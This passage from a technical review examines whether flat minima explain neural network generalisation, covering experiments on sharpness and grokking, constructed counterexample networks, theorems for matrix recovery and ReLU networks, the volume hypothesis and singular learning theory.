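They then rewarded sharp solutions during training instead of the usual flat ones. A ResNet still fitted CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, but its validation accuracy was about 60% instead of 78%. Accuracy fell from about 42% to 38% for a vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and from 44% to 38% for the small language model TinyBERT on classifying film reviews. When the researchers removed the reward halfway through the ResNet run, accuracy recovered to about 78% and the relative-flatness measure fell from 2,210 to 1.9.

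At the same time, they raised the step size from 0.01 to 0.1, began reducing it on a schedule, and added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Any of these changes could have contributed to the recovery. The reward is also higher when the last layer's weights are large and the predictions are uncertain, so it changes more than flatness.

One of Han and colleagues' own tests makes it doubtful that relative flatness is strictly necessary for good generalisation. When they made the reward for sharpness ten times weaker, the ResNet's relative-flatness measure remained high, meaning the solution was still sharp, but its accuracy was only slightly below 78%. They also point out that encouraging relative flatness does not improve generalisation much, although discouraging it does harm.

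### Flat networks that still memorise

In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) tests whether seeking flatness is enough to cause grokking. Harwani trained small transformers with one or two layers on 30% of all sums modulo 97 or 113, using no regularisation, weight decay, SAM, or both weight decay and SAM. The experiments used five random seeds and nine values of ρ. A run counted as successful when training and validation accuracy both exceeded 99%. The table gives averages for the one-layer transformer on sums modulo 97, with ρ = 0.75 for the SAM runs.

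| Training | Successful runs | Passes needed | Validation accuracy (%) | Largest eigenvalue | Relative-flatness proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 of 5 | none succeeded | 26 | 0.0017 | 27 |
| SAM | 0 of 5 | none succeeded | 36 | 0.00004 | 0.26 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 11,169 | 99.9 | 0.16 | 15 |
| SAM and weight decay | 5 of 5 | 3,290 | 99.8 | 0.92 | 784 |

SAM alone gave by far the flattest networks here, but none of them generalised. Over all settings, SAM succeeded in none of 180 runs, while weight decay, with or without SAM, succeeded in 198 of 200. (There are also proofs that SAM can generalise badly, which the next section covers.)

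Adding SAM to weight decay made the networks generalise sooner. With ρ = 1, the one-layer network in the table needed about a quarter as many passes as with weight decay alone. Each SAM update requires two gradients, so this saved about half the computation. For two-layer transformers, the number of passes fell by at most about half, so SAM saved no computation.

These results show that low curvature is not sufficient for generalisation, which is consistent with Han and colleagues' view that a flat network also needs features that represent the data well. The last row challenges their view more directly, because the generalising networks there are sharper than the memorising ones, both by largest eigenvalue and by the relative-flatness proxy.

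But the networks may also differ in confidence. Greater confidence lowers sharpness under cross-entropy loss, and a network trained without weight decay can keep becoming more confident by enlarging its weights. Harwani criticises the relative-flatness measure for depending on confidence, but the largest eigenvalue depends on it too. A fair comparison would hold confidence fixed.

The last column of the table and Han and colleagues' reward for sharpness both use the proxy that Opazo criticised, so neither set of results establishes whether low relative flatness, computed exactly, is necessary for grokking.

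### Two networks with the same trace

Harwani also constructs two networks that fit the same data equally well and have the same trace, though only one has learned the rule. Each input x is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. Suppose d = 10 and the training set contains 100 of the 1,024 possible inputs. Both networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units.

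The memorising network has one hidden unit for each training example. The unit for example x_i has the ten numbers in x_i as its incoming weights, a bias of −9, and the right answer y_i as its outgoing weight. On x_i, the weighted sum is 10, so the unit outputs 10 − 9 = 1. Any other input differs from x_i in at least one place, so the weighted sum is at most 8. Adding the bias gives at most −1, so the unit outputs zero. The network therefore gives the right answer on all 100 training examples and outputs zero on the other 924 inputs.

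The generalising network has only four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two numbers. The unit for the combination (1, −1), for example, has incoming weights of 1 and −1 for those two numbers and zero for the other eight. Its bias is −1 and its outgoing weight is 1·(−1) = −1. When an input begins with 1, −1, the unit's value is 2 − 1 = 1 and the network outputs −1, which is correct. For any other input, this value would be −1 or less, so the unit outputs zero. Together, the four units give the right answer for all 1,024 inputs.

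When the network fits the data exactly under squared error, the trace of the Hessian is the average over the training examples of the squared length of the output's gradient. In both networks, exactly one unit is active on each example, and its value is 1. The gradient has three parts.

- Changing the outgoing weight changes the output at a rate of 1, which contributes 1.
- Changing any of the ten incoming weights changes the output at a rate of 1 or −1, which contributes 10.
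- Changing the bias also changes the output at a rate of 1 or −1, which contributes 1.

The trace is therefore 12 for both networks. The generalising network's zero incoming weights still contribute to the trace, because changing them would change the output.

The largest eigenvalue does differ, but it is larger in the network that generalises. In the memorising network, each example depends on its own unit, so the curvature spreads evenly over 100 directions, each with an eigenvalue of 0.12. In the generalising network, about 25 examples share each unit, and their gradients partly line up. If the training inputs are evenly spread, that network's largest eigenvalue is about 1, so by this measure it is about eight times as sharp as the memorising network.

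The size of the weights correctly distinguishes the two networks. Each memorising unit adds 10 + 81 + 1 = 92 to the sum of squared weights and biases, which totals 9,200. Each generalising unit adds 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the total is 16. Weight decay therefore strongly favours the generalising network. Relative flatness would also favour it, because its value for the outgoing weights is 100 in the memorising network and 4 in the generalising one. But the curvature for that layer is 1 in both networks, so the difference comes entirely from the size of the weights.

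### Why SAM might speed up the change

Harwani explains the speed-up by combining weight decay with linear stability. Suppose we multiply every incoming weight and bias in the memorising network by 0.3 and divide every outgoing weight by 0.3. The outputs stay the same, but the sum of squares falls from 9,200 to about 1,930, so weight decay pushes in this direction. The rescaling also raises the largest eigenvalue from 0.12 to about 1.22.

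Suppose SAM's uphill move is γ times the gradient. Along a direction with curvature h, this move multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 + γh, so the gradient SAM uses is also 1 + γh times as large. SAM can stay at the minimum only if h(1 + γh) ≤ 2/η. With η = 1 and γ = 1, the limit on h is 2 for gradient descent and 1 for SAM. At r = 0.3, gradient descent can therefore stay at the memorising network, while SAM leaves it.

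The theorem does not show that SAM then reaches the generalising network, or that it could stay there. If we rescale the generalising network by the same r = 0.3, its largest eigenvalue is about 8.4, so both methods would leave it. SAM could stay only if the scaling were less extreme or the step size smaller.

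## What has been proved about flat solutions and their error

Harwani's two networks show that the trace cannot always distinguish a network that has learned the rule from one that has memorised the examples. Theorists have proved that sufficiently flat solutions always predict well in some models but can predict poorly in others. The strongest guarantees rely on the strongest assumptions about the model and the data.

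### Recovering a low-rank matrix

Suppose M is an unknown d × d matrix whose rank r is much smaller than d, so about 2·d·r numbers are enough to describe it. We have m measurements of M, each a weighted sum of its entries. The model is a product L·Rᵀ, where L and R have k columns each, and training adjusts L and R until the product reproduces the measurements. Since k can be far larger than r, many matrices other than M may fit perfectly. The two-weight model is the case d = k = 1.

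Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, adjusted if M is not square. They prove that if the measurement weights are independent Gaussian numbers and m is at least a constant times r·d, then with high probability every flattest solution recovers M exactly. For a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2, r·d is 200, while the matrix has 10,000 entries.

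The proof has three steps.

1. If the measurements were simply all the entries of M, the trace would be proportional to the sum of the squared entries of L and R. Among all the ways to write a matrix X as L·Rᵀ, the smallest such sum is twice the nuclear norm of X, which is the sum of its singular values. In the two-weight model with label c, this is the familiar minimum of w1² + w2², namely 2|c|.
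2. With other measurements, the flattest solutions minimise a reweighted nuclear norm among the matrices that fit.
3. Minimising the ordinary nuclear norm recovers a low-rank matrix from about r·d Gaussian measurements, as earlier work had established. Ding and colleagues show that the reweighting is too slight to spoil this.

Preferring flat solutions therefore works here because it is nearly the same as penalising large weights, which suits a low-rank M. If M had full rank and there were fewer than d² measurements, the flattest solution would usually give the wrong matrix. Ding and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of units that square their input, when the labels come from a small network of the same kind.

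Their guarantee is weaker for matrix completion, where each measurement reveals a single entry. They prove only that the flattest solutions are close to M. The proof requires on the order of d^1.5 entries, ignoring logarithms and the rank, while minimising the nuclear norm requires on the order of d. In their experiments, flat solutions recovered M exactly even with fewer entries than the proof requires.

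### Networks with one input

*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* shows that flat minima limit how quickly a neural network's output changes with its input. The argument uses the fact that the network's first layer multiplies its weights by the input.

Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, obtain a precise limit for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single number x as input. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces. Each hidden unit can add a bend at the point where it switches on. If gradient descent with step size η can stay at a solution that fits the data exactly, then

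Σ |change of slope| · g(position) ≤ 1/η − 1/2

where the sum runs over all the bends. The weighting g depends on the training inputs. It is largest near the middle of them and falls to zero at the outermost ones.

A unit with incoming weight w1 and outgoing weight w2 changes the slope by |w1·w2|, and its contribution to the curvature grows with w1² and w2². As in the two-weight model, rescaling the unit therefore cannot lower the sharpness below some minimum. Mulayoff and colleagues show that even the flattest setting of the weights that computes a given function has a largest eigenvalue of at least 1 + 2·Σ, where Σ is the weighted sum above. Gradient descent cannot stay where this eigenvalue exceeds 2/η, which gives the limit on Σ. This limit applies to the function itself, so rescaling the weights does not affect it.

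The limit is much weaker near the edges of the data. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and η = 0.1, so that the weighted sum is at most 9.5. At x = 0, g is about 0.14, so the changes of slope there can add up to about 68. At x = 0.9, g is about 0.00017, so they can add up to about 55,000. There is no limit outside the range of the training inputs.

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, consider labels with random noise. A function that exactly fits noisy labels at n evenly spaced inputs has to zigzag. Neighbouring inputs are about 1/n apart, so the slopes are of order n, and over about n bends the changes of slope add up to order n². Every perfect fit is therefore sharp, with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of order n², and gradient descent cannot stay at one unless its step size is below a constant divided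 by n².

Some training error must remain at larger step sizes, so the limit on bending includes an extra term proportional to the square root of the training loss. Qiao and colleagues use this limit to derive a bound on the generalisation gap.

1. Away from the edges of the data, g is not too small, so the total change of slope is limited.
2. A finite list of functions can approximate every function with this much bending to within ε. The logarithm of the list's length is about ε^(−1/2).
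3. For every function on the list at once, the training error and the expected error on new data differ by at most about ε^(−1/4)·n^(−1/2). Adding the approximation error ε and choosing the best ε gives a gap of about n^(−2/5).

The bound holds for any number of hidden units. If the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, it covers at least the middle two thirds of the interval. If the network also fits the training data in that region at least as well as the true function does, its mean squared distance from the true function falls as n^(−4/5), apart from logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate for functions with limited bending. Kernel methods, which include networks whose features barely change during training, cannot do better than n^(−2/3) in the worst case.

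In this setting, the third premise of the argument from flat minima has been proved for the measure of flatness that determines where gradient descent can stay. Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches a solution with low training loss, although it did in their experiments. A larger step size is not always better, because it can exclude functions with enough bends to follow the true function.

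### A different loss reverses the result

Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, show that under logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, flat solutions can overfit even with one input. They take n evenly spaced points with any labels, each 1 or −1, and construct a network whose output is γ times the label at every point. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most a constant times

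(n²·γ + 1)·e^(−γ)

The factor n² again comes from the zigzags, but the exponential outweighs it. With 100 points and γ = 20, the expression is about 0.0004. A network that confidently memorises random labels can be arbitrarily flat, which is an extreme case of the effect of confidence on sharpness.

Qiao and Wang prove that flat solutions still come close to the best possible rate of convergence between the outermost inputs where the correct prediction is uncertain. But the theorem assumes that the network's error approaches the optimum, however slowly, as the data grow. Flatness only speeds up this convergence, and something else has to ensure it, such as a limit on the size of the weights. In their experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not end at the overconfident solutions, especially when there were many examples.

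### More inputs

Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extended the limit on bending to networks with several inputs. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, then worked out what this limit implies for error on new data. They again use squared error and noisy labels and measure flatness by the largest eigenvalue, with inputs drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions.

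In a network with d inputs, each hidden unit switches on along a flat boundary (a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3). If the data lie in a ball of radius 1 and the boundary is at distance t from its centre, flatness limits the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights, multiplied by about (1 − t)^(d+2). At t = 0.9 this factor is 0.001 when d = 1 and 10^(−22) when d = 20, so flatness places almost no restriction on units near the surface of a high-dimensional ball. Most of the data are also near the surface in high dimensions. The outermost tenth of the radius contains 10% of the data when d = 1 and 88% when d = 20.

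Flat solutions generalise in this setting, since the gap shrinks to zero at least as fast as about n^(−1/(2d+2)). But Liang and colleagues prove that in the worst case it shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), and that the same limit applies to the error against the true function when d is above 1. For d = 1 the formula gives 1/n, but they prove that the error against the true function shrinks no faster than n^(−1/2) in the worst case. This rate is slower than the n^(−4/5) of Qiao and colleagues because the error here includes the edges of the data.

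The table compares these limits with a guarantee for low-norm solutions, which weight decay favours. It leaves out constant factors, which can depend on d.

| Solutions | Rate | Value at n = 1,000,000 | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, d = 1: error falls no faster than | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 | 4 times as much |
| Flat, d = 20: error falls no faster than | n^(−2/21) | 0.27 | about 1,450 times as much |
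| Low norm, any d: gap falls at least as fast as | n^(−1/4) | 0.03 | 16 times as much |

These results give no evidence against flat solutions when the network has one input variable (d = 1). When d is 8 or more, the error of the worst flat solutions falls more slowly as training data is added than the rate guaranteed for low-norm solutions.

The proof of the slow rate constructs functions that are flat but hard to learn.

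1. Cut a thin cap of height ε² off the ball with a flat boundary. About ε^(−(d−1)) such caps fit around the surface without overlapping.
2. Give each cap a hidden unit that is active only there and rises to a height of about 1, and choose the sign of its output freely. Each unit uses up about ε^(2d+2) of what flatness allows, so together they use only about ε^(d+3).
3. The caps make up about ε² of the ball's volume, so getting a constant fraction of the signs wrong causes a mean squared error of about ε².
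4. Only about n·ε² training examples fall inside the caps. With noisy labels, finding ε^(−(d−1)) signs takes at least about that many examples, so n has to reach about ε^(−(d+1)). Until then the error stays near ε², which is n^(−2/(d+1)).

Liang and colleagues found similar units in trained networks and call this neural shattering. Each unit is active on very few examples but has large weights, so the network fits the data in small separate pieces. They trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9, sharpness hovered around the limit of 2.2, each unit was active on at most about 10% of the data, and the mean squared error was about 1.105. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, the units stayed active on many examples and the error was about 0.055. These errors appear to be measured against the noise-free target,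 since the noise had a variance of 1 and an error close to that means the network had copied the noise.

The two runs differ in both step size and weight decay, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of flatness. But in tests of different step sizes in five dimensions, larger steps left more units active on only a small part of the data, even though larger steps lead to flatter solutions.

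### Data that planes can cut apart

Real data do not fill a ball evenly. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) studies how the arrangement of the inputs changes the result. It calls data shatterable if the boundaries of ReLU units can easily divide them into many small, separate groups.

At one extreme, all the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere. A plane can then separate any one input from the rest, so a network with one hidden unit per example can fit any labels. Each unit affects only one of the n examples, which keeps the curvature low. The largest eigenvalue is at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n, where D is the largest absolute value of any label. With 1,000 examples and labels between −1 and 1, this bound is 1.003, so gradient descent could stay at such a solution with a step size of almost 2.

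At the other extreme, the inputs lie in a few balls of low dimension m inside a larger space. The gap for flat solutions then falls at least as fast as about n^(−1/(2m+4)), whatever the dimension of the larger space. For data along a few lines, m = 1 and the bound is about n^(−1/6).

Training gave the same contrast. In 50 dimensions, with noise of variance 1, a network trained on points from a sphere had an error of 1.02 against the noise-free target, and one trained on points from 20 lines had an error of 0.07. Another experiment compared 30,000 MNIST images with 30,000 Gaussian inputs, both labelled using the same target function. The network soon fitted the noise on the Gaussian inputs, but did not do so on the images for tens of thousands of steps. Images lie only roughly near low-dimensional sets, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but the experiment suggests one reason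 flatness might help more on images than the result for the ball implies.

### Equally flat solutions that do and do not generalise

Architecture can matter as much as data. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) compares several versions of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, measuring flatness by the trace. The task, which Harwani later used, is to multiply the first two of d numbers that are each 1 or −1.

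In the first version, the hidden units have no bias (a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum). Wen and colleagues prove that once n exceeds roughly d·log d, every flattest solution has an error of at most about d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. They show that the flattest solutions have small weights, then apply a standard bound for networks with small weights.

Adding biases removes the guarantee. Harwani's memorising and generalising networks each had ten inputs and a trace of 12. If we multiply each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by about 1.82 and divide its outgoing weight by the same number, the trace falls to 2·√11, or about 6.63, in both networks. Wen and colleagues prove that no solution that fits the data exactly can have a lower trace, so both networks are now among the flattest such solutions.

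The bias makes such a difference because it lets a unit be active on only one of the possible inputs. These inputs are the corners of a cube, which all lie on a sphere, so a plane can separate any one of them from the rest. Without a bias, the plane has to pass through the centre of the cube, so the unit is active on at least a quarter of all possible inputs unless all its incoming weights are zero.

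Wen and colleagues also trained these networks with SAM on 100 examples with 30 inputs each, using a batch size of one. They added one version with simplified batch normalisation, which rescales each hidden unit by its typical size over the training data, and another with simplified layer normalisation, which rescales all the hidden units together on each example.

| Network | Do all flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
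|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In the network with biases, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but its predictions were much worse. SAM's accuracy on new inputs began to fall after 4,000 passes through the data. With layer normalisation, some of the flattest solutions again fail on every unseen input, yet SAM found one that was almost always right. The solutions that fail have equally low trace, so something else about the training must have favoured the good one.

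### Failure in a convex problem

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) shows that flatness can also fail when the loss is smooth and convex, so these failures do not require the complicated loss landscapes of neural networks. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and every local minimum of a convex loss is a global one. The paper uses a very demanding definition of flatness, in which a minimum is ρ-flat if the training loss is exactly zero everywhere within distance ρ of it.

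The construction has n training examples, each a string of 2^n random bits. The model has one weight for each bit position and one extra weight u. For each example, ℓ is the length of the vector formed by u and the weights whose bits are 1 in that example. The loss on the example is ½(ℓ − ρ)² if ℓ is greater than ρ, and zero otherwise.

The chance that a particular bit is 0 in all n training examples is 2^(−n). Since there are 2^n bits, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is about 63%. If it happens to bit j, we can set the weight for bit j to 1 and all the others to 0. The training loss is then zero, because bit j is 0 in every training example, and it remains zero after any change to the weights of length up to ρ. But on new data bit j is 1 half the time, and the loss is then ½(1 − ρ)². With ρ = 0.1, the expected loss is about 0.2, however large n is.

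The flat minimum does not improve with more data, but setting u = ρ and every other weight to zero gives no loss on any possible example. This second minimum is sharp, because increasing u by δ raises the loss to ½δ², the fastest rise that the smoothness assumption allows.

Dinh and colleagues had shown that some sharp solutions generalise well. This construction shows that a flat solution can generalise badly, which is more damaging, and it does not depend on rescaling. It does not imply that flat solutions are generally worse. Setting all the weights to zero, for example, gives a solution that is both flat and perfect. The model also needs more weights than there are strings of n bits, where n is the number of examples. With 30 examples, that is over a billion weights.

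Schliserman and colleagues extend the result to training methods, starting with an idealised form of SAM that computes each gradient at the exact worst point within a radius r. They combine many copies of the construction, so that each step moves the weights a little way in a new direction that leaves the training loss unchanged but raises the loss on new data. After T steps of size η, the expected loss on new data is of order η²(r − ρ)²T. For some choices of r, this loss does not shrink as the training set grows, even though the method reaches a flat minimum. SAM itself can fail in a similar way, with a loss of order η²r²T when ρ = 0. In another example, it ends at a sharp minimum although a flat one exists. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD, with suitable settings, achieve the best possible rate in these problems. These are worst cases, with r larger than the flat region's radius, and they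 do not contradict SAM's gains on images.

### The assumptions that matter

With squared error and an exact fit, the Hessian is an average over the training examples. Anything that affects the output on only one of n examples therefore adds little to the curvature, even if it has a large effect on new data. The bad flat solutions on the sphere and the cube rely on hidden units that each respond to only one training example, and the one in the convex problem relies on a weight that doesn't affect the output on any training example.

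The positive theorems assume that the features that could cause errors on new data also affect many training examples. Each Gaussian measurement involves every entry of the matrix. A bend in the middle of an interval affects the output on a large share of the training inputs, and so does a hidden unit without a bias when the inputs lie on the cube. Ding and colleagues' guarantee is weakest for matrix completion, where each measurement involves only one entry. So whether flatness helps depends largely on whether this assumption holds.

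The loss function matters too, because under logistic loss a model with high confidence can be flat however much it has memorised. The true answer must also have the kind of structure that flat solutions tend to have, such as low rank in a matrix or limited bending in a function. The theorems differ in how flat a solution has to be. Those for matrices and for the cube cover only the flattest solutions, and stability alone does not make gradient descent reach them. The results for one input require only a largest eigenvalue below 2/η, so they are closer to describing the solutions that training can reach.

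## Volume and degeneracy: looking beyond curvature

The arguments so far rest mainly on the shape of the loss around a solution. The volume hypothesis is instead that, among parameter settings with low training loss, those that generalise well fill far more of parameter space than those that generalise badly. If so, almost any method that reaches a low loss will find a solution that generalises well, whether or not the method is biased towards flat ones.

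### Size and number

Flat basins tend to be large, and in many dimensions small differences in width become huge differences in volume. In a network with 269,722 parameters, a basin that is 9% wider in every direction has more than 10^10,000 times the volume. But the chance of landing in a given kind of basin also depends on how many basins of that kind there are. Suppose there is one flat basin of volume 1,000 and a million sharp basins of volume 0.01 each. The sharp basins have a total volume of 10,000, so a random search that ends in one of these basins will end in a sharp one ten times out of eleven. The volume hypothesis can therefore hold even if the good solutions are sharp, provided there are enough of them.

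Researchers use the name "volume hypothesis" for two different claims. Fan and colleagues mean that gradient descent is biased towards minima with large volumes. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, mean that networks with low error on new data occupy most of the volume with zero training error. Both claims go beyond local analysis because they depend on how much space other solutions occupy.

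Pakman and colleagues treat volume as a consequence of simplicity bias, which means that far more weight settings compute a given simple function than a given complicated one. They also summarise an argument that random guessing can generalise. Suppose random weights compute the true function with probability 10^(−30), and we draw weights until a network fits 700 training examples. A bad network, meaning one that is wrong on more than 10% of inputs, fits all 700 with probability below 0.9^700, or about 10^(−32). On average, the bad networks that fit have at most about a hundredth of the volume of the true function, so the first network to fit is bad at most about 1% of the time.

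This argument doesn't involve curvature, but it requires the architecture to suit the task. If random weights computed the true function with probability 10^(−3,000), the same guarantee would take about 66,000 examples.

### Poisoned minima

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, looked for bad solutions by "poisoning" the training, adding extra examples from the same source and rewarding the network for getting them wrong. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, a normally trained ResNet-18 and a poisoned one both classified every training image correctly, but their test accuracies were 97.1% and 28.2% respectively. On a simpler problem with points arranged in spirals, they found bad minima close to every point they checked along the path of ordinary SGD, so distance does not explain why SGD avoids them.

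To compare volumes, Huang and colleagues defined a basin as the region around a minimum where the loss is below 0.1. They measured the distance r to its edge in 3,000 random directions and, for d parameters, estimated

volume = (volume of a ball of radius 1) × (average of r^d)

On SVHN, the good basins were larger than the bad ones by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude, which could explain why ordinary training never ends at the poisoned minima. But these are the volumes of single basins, and the numbers of good and bad basins could differ by similarly large factors.

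They also designed a problem in which a preference for large basins should lead to a bad solution. A simple circle separated two classes of points but passed very close to many of them. Instead of the circle, SGD found boundaries that picked out individual points of the rarer class and stayed further from the other points.

### What the volume estimate misses

Fan and colleagues use the same method and describe three weaknesses, one of which is that it counts only points that a straight line from the minimum can reach without leaving the basin. The full low-loss region is often infinite because of rescaling.

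The estimate also depends heavily on the largest distance in the sample. Suppose there are 1,000 parameters and 500 random directions, of which 499 have r = 1 and one has r = 1.1. That one direction raises the average of r^1,000 from 1 to about 5 × 10^38. A narrow basin with a few long directions can therefore look very large if the sample includes one of them.

The third weakness is sensitivity to rescaling, although volume is less affected than curvature. In the two-weight model, the region with loss below 0.02 that straight lines from (1, 1) can reach has an area of about 0.68, and so does the region reached from (10, 0.1). But rescaling does change the volume when the two layers have different numbers of weights, as it does for the box in flat minimum search. Fan and colleagues reduce this problem by scaling each random direction to the size of the weights it changes.

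They argue that the differences between basins are usually much larger than these errors. Most of their comparisons gave the same result with 50 random directions as with 500.

### Sharper solutions from more data

Huang and colleagues compared ordinary solutions with deliberately bad ones, while Fan and colleagues compared them with better ones, obtained by training on more data. A fully connected network trained on 60 MNIST images had a test accuracy of 67.5%, while one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Fan and colleagues measured both basins using the loss on a set of only 60 images. The network trained on 60 images had the larger basin, and random changes to its weights could usually go further before the loss reached the threshold. The flatter network therefore generalised much worse. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

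Some of this difference may come from confidence, since a network trained on a few images can fit them with a wider margin. Still, the result fits the volume hypothesis. The better solution exists in the small dataset's landscape, but its basin is so small that training on that dataset does not find it. Adding data removes most of the large basins, because the networks in them get the new images wrong. Some basins that were relatively small are then among the largest that remain.

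With the amount of data held fixed, Fan and colleagues found the usual relation between basin size and generalisation, with small batches and SAM both leading to larger basins and better test accuracy. Adding wrongly labelled examples also shrank basins more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. Most sharp solutions therefore seem to generalise poorly, even though the best solutions are also sharp.

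On the spirals and on modular addition, training sometimes ended in smaller basins than those of networks trained on more data. During grokking, basin volume fell steadily and test accuracy eventually rose. Fan and colleagues suggest that small basins may be so numerous that they fill more space in total than the large ones. That is possible, but they did not count the basins, and without a count almost any measurement of single basins is compatible with the volume hypothesis.

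### Guessing the weights

A more direct test is to draw weights at random until a network fits the training data, then compare it with a network trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues did this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). According to Fan and colleagues, the randomly drawn networks generalised about as well as the trained ones on small versions of MNIST.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that this comparison made SGD look worse than it is by using a poor initialisation. In their own experiments, with two classes and at most 32 training examples, SGD generalised better than guessing. Widening the networks improved generalisation with SGD but not with guessing, so Peleg and Hein attribute that improvement to SGD. They attribute the harm from added depth to the architecture, because it affected both methods.

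In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about depth for matrix factorisation, proving that guessing generalises better as the model gets deeper and worse as it gets wider. The effect of architecture on volume therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

Guessing quickly becomes impossible as the training set grows. Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the weights and increasingly avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. How strongly it must avoid each combination to visit them all equally often shows how many weight settings produce that combination. They used networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, and compared the most common test accuracy among perfect fits to the training data with the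 test accuracy after training. The table gives test accuracy in percent for their smallest network.

| Training images | MNIST: random fit | MNIST: gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST: random fit | Fashion-MNIST: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The advantage of gradient descent was smaller with 600 training images than with 30 in all six combinations of network and dataset. On MNIST, it fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase. This could reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with a study by Yang and colleagues (2026), which used more data and found that typical low-loss networks often generalise as well as those trained by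 SGD.

However, the trend depends on how one measures the advantage. On MNIST, the random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's advantage grew by this measure. On Fashion-MNIST it shrank.

Batch noise does not explain the advantage either. Full-batch gradient descent had higher average accuracy than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Gradient training seems to have a useful bias of its own here, even without the noise that many accounts of flat minima rely on.

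### When the Hessian is zero

Volume is also useful where curvature gives no information. If every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive, the region with loss less than ε above the minimum is approximately an ellipsoid, and its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2)/√(det H). Like the Laplace approximation, this formula fails if any eigenvalue is zero. Minima with a zero eigenvalue are called degenerate, and they are common in neural networks.

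The losses w1² + w2² and w1²·w2² both have a minimum of zero at the origin. The second is twice the loss of the two-weight model when the label is 0 instead of 1. Its minima are the points on the two axes, and all its second derivatives are zero at the origin, where the axes cross.

The region where w1² + w2² is below ε is a disc of area πε. The region where w1²·w2² is below ε is a cross with long arms. Within the square where w1 and w2 both lie between −1 and 1, its area is 4√ε·(1 + ½·log(1/ε)), which shrinks like √ε·log(1/ε) for small ε.

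| Loss below | Area for w1² + w2² | Area for w1²·w2² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

In singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, the learning coefficient λ describes how fast this volume shrinks. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log(1/ε))^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. For w1² + w2², λ is 1 and m is 1. For w1²·w2², λ is ½ and m is 2. With d parameters and no degeneracy, λ is d/2, and degeneracy makes it smaller. The coefficient can distinguish minima that the Hessian cannot. For a single weight, w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature at the origin, but λ is ¼ for one and 1/6 for the other.

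Rescaling does not change λ, and neither does any other smooth, invertible change of coordinates. In the two-weight model with label 1, λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). But λ also does not depend on steepness, since w² and 1,000·w² both have λ = ½. It therefore cannot replace sharpness in predicting where gradient descent can stay.

### Trading fit against complexity

The learning coefficient matters in Bayesian statistics because it determines how much posterior probability a region receives. Suppose the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives to each label, and L is its lowest value in the region. With n examples, only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of L contribute much. They fill a volume of about n^(−λ), and the probability of the data there is about e^(−nL). Multiplying these and taking the negative log gives Watanabe's free energy, apart from smaller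 terms:

nL + λ·log n

The posterior puts most of its probability where the free energy is lowest. The older Bayesian information criterion has the same form with d/2 in place of λ, so it penalises every parameter, including any that make no difference.

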